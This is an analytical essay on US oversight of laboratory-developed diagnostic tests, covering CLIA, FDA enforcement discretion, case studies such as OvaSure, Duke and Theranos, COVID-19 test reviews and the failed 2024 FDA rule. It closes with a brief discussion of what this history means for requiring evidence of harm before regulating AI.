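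Doctors can easily mistake the reference interval for evidence about disease. If the laboratory flags every reading above 37 units as high, it will flag about 2.5% of healthy people because of how it drew the interval. If 10,000 people take the test and five have pancreatic cancer, about 250 healthy people will get a high result. Even if the assay catches all five cancers, only about 2% of the people it flags will have the disease. The laboratory has followed the rule, but its file contains no evidence of how many of the cancers the assay catches.

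A registration certificate lets a new laboratory test patients before its first inspection. The inspectors may be from a state agency working for CMS or from a private accreditation body that CMS has approved. The laboratory must keep its validation records for as long as it uses the test.

CMS oversight leaves out more than clinical validity. The FDA pointed out in its Federal Register proposal that CMS does not regulate how a laboratory controls the design of a test, or protect patients who take part in clinical research on it. The laboratory has to record complaints and investigate them "when appropriate", but it may never hear of the most important errors. For example, a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour may not think to tell a laboratory in another state.

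### One laboratory, a national market

When the FDA began to leave LDTs alone, a test run in one laboratory usually served one community. Couriers, automation and cheap genetic sequencing later let a company collect samples by post from the whole country, run them in one building and still meet the single-laboratory condition.

The tests also changed. The agency pointed out that many LDTs now depend on complex instruments and software, and that some combine several measurements into a diagnostic score without showing the doctor how. Laboratories use LDTs to screen for common diseases, predict a patient's risk and choose cancer drugs. The doctor who receives the score may be a thousand miles from the laboratory and know nothing about the test beyond what is in the report.

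A widely used LDT can still be a good test. In *LDTs in Flux* (2026), a discussion among laboratory directors, Willrich describes an LDT that detects abnormal antibody proteins in the blood. Willrich's laboratory has used it on more than 500,000 cases and considers it about ten times as sensitive as the older method. Half the tests at Willrich's institution are LDTs. Another director, Dietzen, runs laboratories for children, a market too small for most kit makers. Many FDA-approved methods were never tested on children, so Dietzen's staff often have to build their own. Dietzen also admits that a few laboratories have used the LDT label to escape scrutiny.

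Legitimate and evasive tests reached patients by the same route, and the FDA had little information to tell them apart because the exemption meant laboratories did not have to register LDTs or report harm. The agency wrote that it could not assess the scale of the problem until it collected such reports systematically.

### What the exemption did to competition

Suppose a kit maker spends $6 million on patient studies and an FDA application for a genetic test and expects to sell 200,000 tests. It needs to recover $30 on each one. A laboratory that builds its own version with $500,000 of bench work needs to recover only $2.50 per test at the same volume. The kit maker's spending also helps the laboratory, which can tell doctors about the published studies because they support the link between the gene and the disease for both products.

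The FDA saw this pattern in companion diagnostics, the tests that doctors need before prescribing certain drugs. After it approved a manufacturer's test, laboratories offered comparable ones as LDTs. The agency also observed that the industry had come to treat enforcement discretion as "an alternative pathway to market", and that companies were announcing plans to launch products as LDTs. It doubted some firms' claimed connections to laboratories.

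Laboratories had a reason to avoid learning too much about how well their tests worked. The FDA reported that several had applied for authorisation, failed to meet the requirements and then sold the tests anyway. These tests included one for Alzheimer's disease with inadequate validation data, a test of the KIF6 gene, and one for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, that missed many patients. A kit maker that fails FDA review cannot sell its product, but these laboratories lost only the application fee and the effort of applying.

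Unlike a kit maker, which can sell to thousands of laboratories, an LDT developer has to bring every sample to its own laboratory. This is a serious handicap when doctors need an answer within hours. *LDTs in Flux* gives the example of busulfan, a drug whose next dose depends on how much of it is still in the patient's blood. Delay matters much less for a genetic test that a patient takes once, so the exemption was worth most in fields such as inherited risk, where a result can affect decisions for years.

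The number of kits that companies abandoned because of this competition is unknown. The FDA cited arguments that kit makers hold back from developing new tests but gave no count. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, has long asked that every test developer meet the same FDA standards, which would also benefit its members commercially. The cost difference is real, but its effect on innovation is hard to measure.

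### Materials labelled "research use only"

The FDA did regulate what went into LDTs. Under the 1997 rule, a company may sell an analyte specific reagent, the active ingredient that recognises the target, to CLIA laboratories for clinical use. The maker must register, follow manufacturing standards and report harms. It may not claim that the reagent works in any particular test, so the laboratory has to show that itself. The laboratory's report must state that the FDA has not cleared or approved the test.

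Companies sell many other antibodies, chemicals and instruments labeled "research use only", which they may not promote for diagnosing patients. The label had much less effect on buyers than on sellers while the FDA was generally not enforcing its requirements for LDTs. In 2023 the agency noted that laboratories were more often building LDTs with components not legally sold for clinical use.

Even specialists describe differently what an LDT may contain. According to Robinson and colleagues, it may contain only materials made in-house, general-purpose chemicals and analyte specific reagents. In *LDTs in Flux*, Van Wijk understood the 2024 rule to let a laboratory include a research-only component if it had checked the component properly. Running a complete research-only kit without modification is riskier, because the FDA may consider the kit a mislabelled diagnostic product and has sent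 warning letters to manufacturers in such cases. Van Wijk was less sure how CLIA inspectors would treat such a kit.

The risk to patients comes mainly from changes between batches. If the laboratory built its pancreatic cancer assay around a research antibody, the next batch of antibody might bind the protein slightly differently. CLIA requires laboratories to recheck calibration at least every six months and normally after a complete change of reagents. That check would expose a shift in the readings of known samples, but it could miss a batch that binds the purified protein well and fails to bind the altered form found in some tumours.

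Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* explains that, despite the 2025 court ruling, the FDA still regulates test components, kits sold to other laboratories and some diagnostic software. The law firm expects the agency to use these powers narrowly.

### The partial substitutes

Four other checks overlap with what an FDA reviewer would do.

| Check | What it examines | When | Which tests escape it |
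|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency testing | Whether the laboratory reads outside samples correctly | Usually three times a year, once testing is under way | Tests for which no programme supplies samples |
| Private accreditation | The laboratory's own records, sometimes including clinical validity | At periodic inspections | Tests in laboratories that choose government inspection |
| New York State review | Analytic and clinical validity | Before use on patients | Tests that no New York patient takes |
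| MolDX | Clinical validity and clinical utility | Before Medicare pays | Non-molecular tests and those that laboratories do not bill to Medicare |

Proficiency testing sends laboratories samples whose contents they do not know, with at least five samples per round for most substances on the government's list. A haemoglobin reading must fall within 4% of the target value, and a reading of CA 125, a protein linked to ovarian cancer, within 20%. The target is often the average of all participants' readings, so laboratories that share the same error can all pass. A laboratory can also measure CA 125 perfectly without showing that the result helps find early cancer in healthy women. The FDA has publicly warned about tests sold for ovarian cancer screening.

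A new LDT may have no proficiency testing programme, since no other laboratory runs the test. The laboratory must then verify the test's accuracy at least twice a year, by a method it chooses. The Association for Molecular Pathology argues that proficiency surveys have shown excellent performance by LDTs in its field for a decade or more. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but the surveys are good evidence that laboratories can find common mutations in a prepared sample, although they were not designed to show what those mutations mean for a patient.

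Pap smears are an exception. The slides used to test staff contain cells from real patients, so CLIA requires a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis on any slide that shows cancer or precancerous changes. Staff who call a high-grade lesion normal lose points instead of scoring zero. The scheme tests the person reading the slide, but it grades their answers against the patient's diagnosis.

A laboratory can choose routine inspection by a private accreditor instead of the government. The College of American Pathologists, one of the main accreditors, goes beyond CLIA by including clinical validity in its checklist and requiring laboratories to list their LDTs. Genzen, who works at ARUP Laboratories, argues in *LDTs in Flux* that CMS could combine such lists into a public register without involving the FDA. But inspectors look at the evidence the laboratory chose to collect, usually after it has begun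 selling the test. CMS audits the accreditors by inspecting a sample of their laboratories. In an example from the rules, auditors find 60 deficient laboratories among 200. The accreditor had caught 22 of them, and the 38 it missed give a "rate of disparity" of 19%.

New York's review comes closest to the FDA's, since reviewers from outside the laboratory look at clinical validity before patients take the test. It covers samples from New York wherever the laboratory is, so a company that wants national sales can hardly avoid it. The state also publishes a database of LDTs it has approved. Patients elsewhere benefit indirectly when a laboratory improves its evidence for New York, but a company can still sell them a test the state has not approved. The review is more thorough for some tests than for others. The Wadsworth Center's *Frequently Asked Questions about LDTs* describes tiers of evaluation,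 a risk attestation form, and exemptions from the full submission.

MolDX is a Medicare programme for molecular tests, which mostly examine DNA or RNA. Palmetto GBA, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, started it in 2011, and contractors covering many other states have joined. Its reviewers consider whether a test identifies the condition and whether the result improves care, so MolDX can be stricter than the FDA on clinical utility. If reviewers assess a test poorly, the laboratory may still sell it to anyone else who will pay. Medicare mainly covers people over 65 and does not pay for most screening of healthy people, so prenatal screening and many inherited-risk tests are largely outside the programme.

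A laboratory that avoids New York samples, does not bill Medicare and chooses government inspection can therefore sell a new test in the rest of the country without any outside review of its clinical validity. A large, reputable laboratory will probably go through all four checks. Companies that want to sell in every market face the most scrutiny, while those with the least evidence can avoid it by choosing where to sell.

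### How an unwritten exemption grows

In 1976, the conditions of the time kept the exemption small, so the FDA had no need to write a limit into it. When technology removed those conditions, the exemption expanded without a new decision. A company could then test the whole country from one building without premarket review, which nobody at the FDA had decided to allow in 1976. Each new test was only a little more ambitious than tests already on sale, so the agency had no obvious point at which to object.

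If the FDA had stated in 1980 that its enforcement discretion covered only tests for an institution's own patients, the first company to advertise a test nationally would have needed review or a formal change of policy. But that limit would also have restricted useful tests. Hospitals across the country depend on ARUP for tests for disorders so rare that no manufacturer will make a kit. A better rule might have combined factors such as the number of patients, the seriousness of the decision and whether a reviewed test already existed.

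Reliance on the exemption grew as companies invested in laboratories, hospitals planned around LDTs, and doctors prescribed drugs based on the results. By 2023 the FDA could not start enforcing the old rules immediately, even though it believed they had always applied. It proposed a four-year transition and accepted that some tests would disappear. After receiving comments, it decided this was still too disruptive and exempted most tests already on sale from premarket review, citing "patient access and reliance". Its main estimate of the annual cost fell from $5.87 billion in the proposal to $1.29 billion in the final rule, partly because of that concession.

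Under the concession, a laboratory could have kept selling a poorly validated test from 2015, while a competitor with a better test in 2028 would first have had to show the FDA that the test worked.

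## The evidence that unreviewed tests caused harm

Hospitals relied heavily on the exemption, so the FDA needed to show that the exemption had hurt people before ending it. In its fullest attempt, on November 16, 2015, the agency published 20 case studies of LDTs that it said had harmed patients or might have. The legal scholar Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory-Developed Tests*, noted that they appeared just before a congressional hearing on the subject. The FDA may have chosen the timing because of questions about evidence of harm at an earlier hearing.

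The agency chose 20 cases that illustrated what could go wrong, so they cannot show how common such failures were. It had no list of LDTs from which to draw a sample.

Four weeks later the Association for Molecular Pathology replied to each case and argued that FDA oversight might have prevented harm in only a few.

| Test | The FDA's objection | The association's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease | Many people with positive results did not have the disease | FDA-cleared tests also give many false positives |
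| OvaCheck (ovarian cancer) | No proof that it detected the cancer | Nobody sold it in the United States, because other scientists found the flaws |
| OvaSure (ovarian cancer) | Inflated predictive value | The test "lacks validity" |
| PreOvar (ovarian cancer risk) | No proof that the gene variant raises risk | No doctor should operate because of a screening result |
| Whooping cough | False positives led doctors to declare an outbreak that did not exist | The test was sound, and doctors misinterpreted it |
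| Oncotype DX HER2 (breast cancer) | Missed tumours with high HER2 | Doctors choose treatment using a separate HER2 test |
| HPV tests using SurePath fluid (cervical cancer) | Unknown sensitivity | Missed infections appeared only after five weeks of storage |
| Prenatal DNA screening | Too little proof of accuracy | It beats older screening, and doctors should confirm positive results |
| FM/a (fibromyalgia) | No proven link between marker and disease | Experts under a modernised CLIA could judge it |
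| KIF6 (heart disease) | Inadequate validation of the marker | Experts under a modernised CLIA could judge it |
| Target Now (choice of cancer drug) | No proof that its suggestions helped | Patients had few other options |
| Prolaris (prostate cancer) | No proof of better outcomes | Retrospective studies support it, and Medicare pays for it |
| XMRV (chronic fatigue syndrome) | Later research disproved the link with the virus | Few doctors relied on it |
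| CARE Clinics (autism) | Markers unrelated to autism led to needless treatment | The clinics practised bad medicine |
| Chelation challenge (metal poisoning) | People with positive results may not be poisoned | Practitioners misused accurate tests |
| Omapro (leukaemia drug) | Two tests that were not comparable selected patients for a trial | The FDA had accepted two tests for an earlier drug |
| Duke predictors (choice of chemotherapy) | Data errors and no clinical validation | Doctors never used it outside research |
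| Vitamin D | Faulty calibration | CLIA inspectors should deal with this |
| OncoVue (breast cancer risk) | No proof of how it performs in clinical use | It only adds to other information about risk |
| BRAF (melanoma drug) | No proof that LDTs beat the approved test | The approved test reliably finds only one mutation |

The FDA estimated costs for only a few of the tests. It put the cost of each false negative HER2 result from Oncotype DX at $775,278. HER2 is a protein that some breast tumours make in excess. Patients with such tumours can benefit from the drug trastuzumab, so a false negative may deprive them of an effective treatment. But the agency had no count of these errors, so it could not estimate their total cost.

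The Association for Molecular Pathology added that doctors normally order a separate HER2 test before Oncotype DX, which is meant to predict whether the cancer will return. If so, many of the false negatives would not have affected treatment. The FDA's concern still has some merit, because doctors had asked to see Oncotype DX's HER2 figure to compare it with their usual tests, which sometimes gave ambiguous results.

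### OvaSure

LabCorp, one of the largest American laboratory companies, began selling OvaSure in June 2008 for women at high risk of ovarian cancer. Researchers at Yale had developed the test, which combined measurements of six blood proteins. They reported a sensitivity of 95.3%, a specificity of 99.4% and a positive predictive value of 99.3%. A woman who saw the last figure would conclude that a positive result almost certainly meant cancer.

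With that sensitivity and specificity, a positive predictive value of 99.3% is possible only if nearly half the women tested have cancer. About 1 in 2,500 postmenopausal women has ovarian cancer at any one time. If 100,000 of them took the test, it would catch about 38 of the 40 cancers and give about 600 false positives, so only about 6% of positive results would be right. The proportion would be higher among women at high risk, but still far below 99%. Some women with false positives might have had healthy ovaries removed.

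In September 2008 the FDA told LabCorp that OvaSure did not qualify for enforcement discretion because Yale, not LabCorp, had designed it. LabCorp withdrew the test the next month. The case shows that a large, established company could sell an invalid test while holding a CLIA certificate. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm followed, because OvaSure was on sale for about four months and the FDA had no count of the operations that resulted.

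### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

Researchers at Duke University believed that patterns of gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy would work on it. In 2007 the university began three trials that used these predictors to assign drugs to cancer patients. Two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce the published results and found basic mistakes. Some lists of genes were off by one row, which matched measurements to the wrong genes. In places the labels for tumours that resisted a drug and tumours that responded to it were reversed, so a predictor built on them would recommend the drug least likely to help. Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after an internal review and closed them permanently in 2010.

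The Association for Molecular Pathology is right that the trials were research, so they are poor evidence about LDTs on sale. But its statement that the test "did not cause patient harm" goes too far, because more than 100 patients had enrolled and nobody can be sure what treatment they would have received otherwise.

The association also argues that FDA review could not have uncovered falsified data. But Baggerly and Coombes found the errors from outside Duke, largely from public data, and a reviewer with the complete files would have had a better chance of finding them. The association itself reports that an FDA audit in 2011 found Duke had never filed the application the agency requires before a trial of a risky experimental device.

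### Which of the other objections hold

Forcing doctors to use the approved tests would also have caused harm. The association's strongest example is BRAF, a gene whose mutations determine whether certain melanoma drugs will work. The approved test reliably detected only the V600E mutation, so patients with another one, V600K, could have missed a useful drug. The approved test for KRAS, a gene doctors test to choose drugs for bowel cancer, was similarly limited. It covered one region of the gene after medical guidelines had begun to recommend testing more of it, and only LDTs covered the rest.

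The association is also right to ask what doctors would use instead. The older blood screening for Down's syndrome gives false positives in 5% to 6% of pregnancies, while the association cites a rate of 0.08% for the newer DNA screening. A false positive can lead to amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. In one economic model, DNA screening cut invasive procedures by 60%. The older screening was also an LDT, so it had not passed FDA review for this purpose either.

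Several cases have little to do with whether the FDA reviews LDTs. OvaCheck never went on sale in the United States. The autism clinics were giving children treatments that no medical body accepts, and the association found no evidence that a CLIA laboratory ran the clinics' tests. In a chelation challenge, a practitioner gives the patient a drug that draws metals out of the body, then sends urine to a laboratory that may not know about the drug. FDA review of the laboratory's method would not stop this practice.

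The association is less convincing when it blames doctors. It says the whooping cough test at the Dartmouth-Hitchcock hospital in New Hampshire harmed no patients. But the New York Times reported in 2007 that thousands of people had taken antibiotics and that the hospital had told 142 people they appeared to have the disease. The association often replies that a competent doctor would confirm a positive result. But a doctor decides how far to trust a new test partly from what its developer reports, and in the case of OvaSure that information was badly wrong.

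The association's arithmetic on Lyme disease is also wrong. The FDA had mentioned eight false positives at a laboratory that ran 50,000 to 70,000 tests, and the association calculated that only 0.016% of results were false positives. But those eight were only the reported ones. If 45,000 of 50,000 people tested were healthy and the test wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be 2,250 false positives, and the FDA would hear about hardly any of them. The association says on the same page that Lyme tests commonly give false positives.

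In its reply, the Association for Molecular Pathology also conceded weaknesses in CLIA. For eight of the 20 tests, including OvaSure, FM/a and OncoVue, it recommended that outside experts examine the test through CLIA. On the HPV tests, it said that CLIA had failed to make laboratories validate the fluid they were using. Its defense of CLIA therefore relied on changes that had not been made.

### Comparing laboratory-developed and approved tests

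Case studies cannot show whether LDTs are worse than approved tests in general. Kim, Bartley and colleagues (2018) used better data for that question in *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays*. They analysed 6,897 answers from the College of American Pathologists' proficiency testing for BRAF, KRAS and EGFR, a gene that guides treatment of lung cancer. Laboratories using LDTs and those using approved kits both got more than 97% right, and neither group was consistently better on rare mutations.

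The researchers said in an interview, *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable*, that they were all members of the College's oncology committee or its staff. The College accredits laboratories and runs the programme, so it has an interest in the result, although scoring against known samples leaves limited room for bias. A bigger complication is that more than 60% of the laboratories with an approved kit had changed the procedure, for instance to accept more kinds of sample, which legally turned their kits into LDTs. The study therefore mostly compared laboratory-built tests with modified kits.

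If laboratories get each answer right 97% of the time and errors fall at random, about 26% of them will get at least one of ten samples wrong. *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma* describes a scheme that sent ten tumour samples to 88 laboratories as they moved to broader testing of KRAS and the related gene NRAS. Twenty-three laboratories (26%) reported at least one false positive or false negative, and another nine missed the deadline. After a second round, 79 of the 88 had passed.

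Laboratories disagreed much more on harder samples. *Results of the UK NEQAS for Molecular Genetics reference sample analysis* describes a British exercise in which only 36.8% to 69% of laboratories correctly identified the KRAS mutations that matter for treatment. Only 4.3% of the gene copies in the sample carried these mutations, which may explain the poor results.

Dutch laboratories did far better in *RAS testing in metastatic colorectal cancer*, agreeing with a reference laboratory on every sample both had tested. But the reference laboratory also found ten mutations that the others had not tested for. A bowel cancer patient with an undetected RAS mutation may receive an antibody drug that cannot work, even if the laboratory made no error on the mutations it tested for.

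The European schemes did not compare LDTs with FDA-approved kits, but a cancer trial provides one such comparison for EGFR. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* gives a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 99.3% for the approved test, compared with 96.8% and 97.8% for the trial's LDTs. The LDTs gave no usable result for 15.6% of samples, compared with 8.9% for the approved test. Laboratories that serve a clinical trial may be better than average, and the paper describes published data on LDTs as sparse. *The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing*, a review, mentions several other exercises that found significant differences between LDTs and approved tests. Good laboratories can probably match approved kits on common mutations, but the evidence for other tests is thin.

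Researchers had already established what the mutations in Kim's study mean for treatment, so the tests mainly had to detect them accurately. OvaSure's flaw was in its clinical validity, which proficiency testing does not measure.

### What the FDA found in COVID-19 tests

During the pandemic, the FDA had a rare chance to examine many laboratories' tests together. In a public health emergency, it normally requires authorisation before a new test is used, but the test need only be reasonably likely to work, which is a lower standard than usual. On February 29, 2020, with testing far behind demand, the agency let qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated themselves and apply for authorisation afterwards.

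The Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) reports that seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA then analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed diagnostic tests and found design or validation problems in 82 of them, or 66%. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021), the FDA helped many of the developers correct the faults.

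These figures are more informative than the 20 case studies because the FDA counted the good applications as well as the bad. But a validation problem may mean that a laboratory tried too few samples, not that its test was inaccurate. Developers were short of patient samples, and only 28% of those the inspector general surveyed had ever taken a product through FDA clearance or approval. The FDA also found similar problems in commercial manufacturers' tests, so the figures are not evidence that laboratories were worse. The inspector general could not say how the policy had affected public health.

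Selling first and reviewing later failed more clearly with antibody tests, which detect past infection. From March 16, 2020, developers could sell them without applying for authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercially manufactured antibody tests were on the market, some with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval. The FDA then arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the products. Two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of tests allowed on sale.

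Requiring review also limited testing early in the pandemic. The first authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For weeks, many public health laboratories could not use it, and no other test was authorised. One developer told the inspector general that before February 29 the obstacles were so high that it could not apply.

### What Theranos does and does not show

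Theranos, a Californian company, claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. It began testing customers of Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Its own analyser handled only a small share of the tests. Staff ran many others on commercial machines they had adapted for tiny, diluted samples, which made those tests LDTs. Almost none had gone through FDA review.

CMS inspected Theranos's main laboratory in September 2015, after a former employee wrote to the agency. The inspectors concluded that the laboratory's blood-clotting tests put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016. By then Theranos had voided two years of results from its own analyser.

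The Theranos case therefore supports the laboratories' claim that CLIA covers inaccurate measurement. Doctors have known for decades what a clotting time means, so the scandal is not evidence about tests that lack clinical validity. But enforcement under CLIA came late. According to John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, a routine inspection in 2013 missed the problem because staff never showed the inspector the room with the company's own analysers.

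An FDA reviewer would have asked for accuracy data before the first sale. That might have stopped Theranos, though a company willing to hide a room from inspectors could also have falsified its data. The FDA did have authority over one component, the company's tiny blood tube. In 2015 it declared the tube an uncleared device, and Theranos stopped using it for nearly all its tests.

The Theranos case is not evidence of how ordinary laboratories behave, and no one established how many patients the company injured. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Those charges were for fraud, so the acquittal does not mean the test results were accurate.

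### Why nobody could calculate a rate of harm

The FDA could not calculate a rate of harm because it knew neither how many patients bad tests had injured nor how many had taken tests. In *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the economic analysis of its 2024 rule, the agency acknowledged that it did not know exactly how many laboratories the rule would affect. It used New York figures to estimate the share of laboratories that make LDTs. One commenter put the total number of tests at 160,000, or 13 per laboratory, while others suggested 92 to 310 per laboratory.

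The Association for Molecular Pathology dismissed the 20 cases as a tiny fraction of all LDTs. Out of 160,000 tests, they would be 1 in 8,000. But that would be the failure rate only if the FDA had found every bad test, which it could not do without mandatory harm reports. Patients may never learn that a wrong test result led to an unnecessary operation or a missed cancer.

The FDA's later evidence had the same weakness. Cooley's *Proposed Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests Takes Center Stage* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that by 2023 the FDA believed the situation was getting worse, citing scientific studies, complaints, its own reviews, news articles and class action lawsuits. ADLM objected that much of this was anecdotal or came from the popular press. The objection is fair, although the FDA did not claim to have measured a rate. Medical Economics (2023) reported that the agency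 wrote that its studies "do not mean that every laboratory is manufacturing bad tests".

This uncertainty carried through to the FDA's estimate of its rule's benefits, which ranged from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion a year, with a main estimate of $3.51 billion. The agency expected the rule to cost $1.29 billion, so the result would be a net loss at the low end of that range.

### Asking for proof of harm before regulating AI

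People who want proof of harm before governments regulate AI are asking for a figure that nobody produced in nearly fifty years of LDTs. That figure would be at least as hard to obtain for AI. If a hospital's model fails to flag a deteriorating patient, the record shows a late diagnosis but may not mention the missing alert. Chatbot developers seldom learn what happened to their users. A low number of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety unless someone has a duty to look for injuries.

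The LDT record is also a reason not to rely on lists of bad cases. Twenty cases of harmful chatbot advice would not show that chatbots give worse advice than the websites people would otherwise read. Regulators who looked only at such cases could easily require something like the approved BRAF test, which passed review but could still leave out patients whom a newer product would have helped.

The COVID-19 review is a better model. A regulator could draw AI products at random from a register, test them on patients from hospitals that did not help build them, and publish how many do well and how many fall short. Such a study would find poor validation more often than injury. Regulators and developers would have to agree beforehand how much poor validation justifies stricter rules, or they would repeat the argument over the 82 laboratory tests.

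It makes sense to ask for strong evidence of harm before imposing full premarket review, which is expensive and can delay useful products. Asking for the same evidence before requiring registration and harm reporting is circular, because those requirements produce the evidence. The FDA's 2024 rule would have started with harm reporting in May 2025, but a court struck it down five weeks earlier.

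## Why the attempts to require FDA review of these tests failed

The court ruling of March 31, 2025 ended an effort that had begun in June 2010, when the FDA said it was reconsidering its exemption for LDTs. The agency first tried guidance, then waited for Congress to pass a law, and finally wrote a rule. Laboratories objected that review would deprive patients of useful tests, that the FDA could not handle the work, and that testing was outside the agency's authority, and the FDA answered some of these objections much better than others.

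### Rare diseases and delay

Laboratories warned that FDA review would end some tests for rare diseases, and a simple calculation supports the warning. Suppose a submission costs $300,000 and the laboratory expects to use the test for five years. The submission adds $1.50 to the cost of each test if the laboratory tests 40,000 patients a year, but $1,500 if it tests 40. Many laboratories would drop a test with so few patients, and a kit maker would have even less reason to sell a kit for it.

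Genetic testing raised a related problem. One comment on the FDA's proposal said the agency required 3 to 20 positive samples for every variant in every type of specimen. A laboratory may sequence a gene with hundreds of known variants, some of which occur in only a few families, so it could never collect that many samples of each. In its 2024 rule, the FDA replied that it takes rarity into account and does not necessarily ask for 20 positive samples of each variant. A laboratory can instead show that its method works on a representative set of variants of each type. The agency listed sequencing tests that had already passed review, including some made by laboratories.

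That answer on sequencing was good, but the FDA's answer on rare diseases in general was weaker. The rule waived premarket review of tests for unmet needs, but only if the laboratory belonged to the healthcare system treating the patient. The FDA reasoned that this setting has safeguards that other laboratories lack. A children's hospital could therefore have built a test for its own patients without that review. ARUP, which serves hospitals around the country, could not have offered the same new test without FDA review or New York's approval.

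State public health laboratories had the same complaint. They screen newborns for inherited disorders, and some disorders on the recommended national screening list have no FDA-authorised test. The FDA refused to extend the waiver to these laboratories. A separate concession would have let them keep using their existing tests, but a disorder added to the list in 2029 would have needed a new test, which the waiver would not have covered.

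Laboratories also feared that review would slow changes to tests already in use. For example, tests of whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection depend on a threshold, called a breakpoint, above which the laboratory reports the bacterium as resistant. Experts revise these thresholds as resistance spreads. The FDA said it had cleared more than 60 such tests together with a plan for adopting new thresholds, so manufacturers could update them without another review.

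The FDA also cited a survey in which at least 95% of accredited laboratories used automated commercial systems for this work. Depending on the antibiotic, between 37.9% and 70.5% of laboratories were still using outdated thresholds. The agency used these figures to show that most of the tests were not LDTs. But the figures also give the laboratories' position some support, since the old thresholds persisted while nearly all laboratories used commercial systems.

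### Staff and money

The FDA would have had to find reviewers for a very large number of tests. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the lawyer Papagiannopoulos cites the agency's estimates that the rule would initially affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, and then about 10,013 new tests every year.

The rule limited the burden of review in several ways. Most existing tests would never have needed FDA review, and neither would new tests that New York State had approved. Review would have started with high-risk tests. A laboratory that applied on time could have kept selling its test while it waited for a decision, so an FDA backlog would not have taken that test away from patients. But a laboratory that invented a test after the deadline would have had to wait for a decision before selling it.

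During the pandemic, the FDA authorised 116 COVID-19 tests from laboratories, which shows that it could work with developers who had never dealt with it before. But it used the looser emergency standard, and 116 is only about 1% of the new LDTs it expected each year. Many of those new LDTs would have been low-risk tests that needed no review. Even so, the laboratories had good reason to doubt that the agency could keep up.

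Opponents could cite the FDA's own cost projection of $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades, or $566 million to $3.56 billion a year. If the 1,181 laboratories split the FDA's main annual estimate of $1.29 billion equally, each would pay about $1.1 million a year, although that estimate includes some of the FDA's own spending. The agency conceded that higher costs might raise prices and leave laboratories with less money to develop tests.

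An average of $1.1 million a year would be a serious expense for a hospital laboratory, though a small one for a national company. A laboratory with three tests would pay less than one with three hundred, but it would still need someone who understood the FDA's rules on quality systems and harm reporting. The law allows the agency to waive some application fees for small businesses, but this would not have helped much because the studies and staff can cost more than the fee.

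The largest laboratories fought the rule even though its costs would have weighed more heavily on small firms relative to their size. The largest laboratories offer the most tests, so they faced the largest bills. They also had the most to lose from giving up an exemption that let them compete with kit makers on favourable terms.

### Medical practice and the adequacy of CLIA

Laboratories also argued that testing is a professional service, because a doctor orders the test for a particular patient and trained staff run it and help interpret the result. In the FDA's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024), government lawyers answered that Congress had already considered practitioners who make devices. The device law has a narrow exception for licensed practitioners who personally make a device solely for use in their own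 practice. A company that tests samples from fifty states for doctors it has never met falls well outside that exception.

The argument that laboratory testing is medical practice fits some laboratories much better than others. A hospital pathologist who adapts a stain for one patient's tumour is plainly practising medicine. A company that advertises a cancer test nationally and reports a score is closer to selling a product, even if a pathologist signs the report. The exemption had covered both, so its defenders could always cite the hospital pathologist as their example.

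The remaining objection was that CLIA already protected patients. Besides the fact that CLIA does not address clinical validity, the FDA's best reply was the case of biotin, a vitamin that many people take in high doses as a supplement. Many assays use biotin, so these supplements can distort their results. Any one laboratory would see an occasional odd result and have little reason to suspect the vitamin. The FDA found the cause because several manufacturers had to report such errors to it and its staff compared the reports.

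The companies then redesigned the affected kits, which were listed in the FDA's database. LDTs were not listed, so the agency did not know which laboratories' tests might have the same fault, and it warned in 2024 that some laboratories could still be reporting wrong results. Under CLIA, each laboratory investigates complaints separately. That system can catch a badly run laboratory, but it is poorly suited to finding a weakness that many tests share.

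The FDA had a similar experience with computer security. It issued two warnings about security flaws in instruments, and laboratories using the research-only versions might not otherwise have learned that theirs had the same flaws. Both cases strongly support registration and harm reporting, but they offer weaker support for premarket review, since reviewers had cleared the kits that biotin interfered with.

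### The two coalitions

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade body whose members include Quest Diagnostics, Labcorp, Mayo Clinic Laboratories and ARUP, led the opposition. On May 29, 2024, 23 days after the FDA published the rule, the association and HealthTrackRx, a company that tests for infectious diseases, filed their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024). The Association for Molecular Pathology and Michael Laposata, a pathologist, sued separately in August, and the courts combined the two cases. ADLM and other professional bodies, including the American Society for Microbiology and the American Society for Clinical Pathology, filed a supporting brief.

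Public Citizen, a consumer group, filed a brief supporting the FDA with the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, the Association for Clinical Oncology, Friends of Cancer Research, and groups for patients with brain tumours and ovarian cancer. Most of the professional societies whose members run the tests opposed the agency in court. The dispute was not simply between people who run tests and people who depend on the results, because oncologists order LDTs every day and many of the opponents treat patients.

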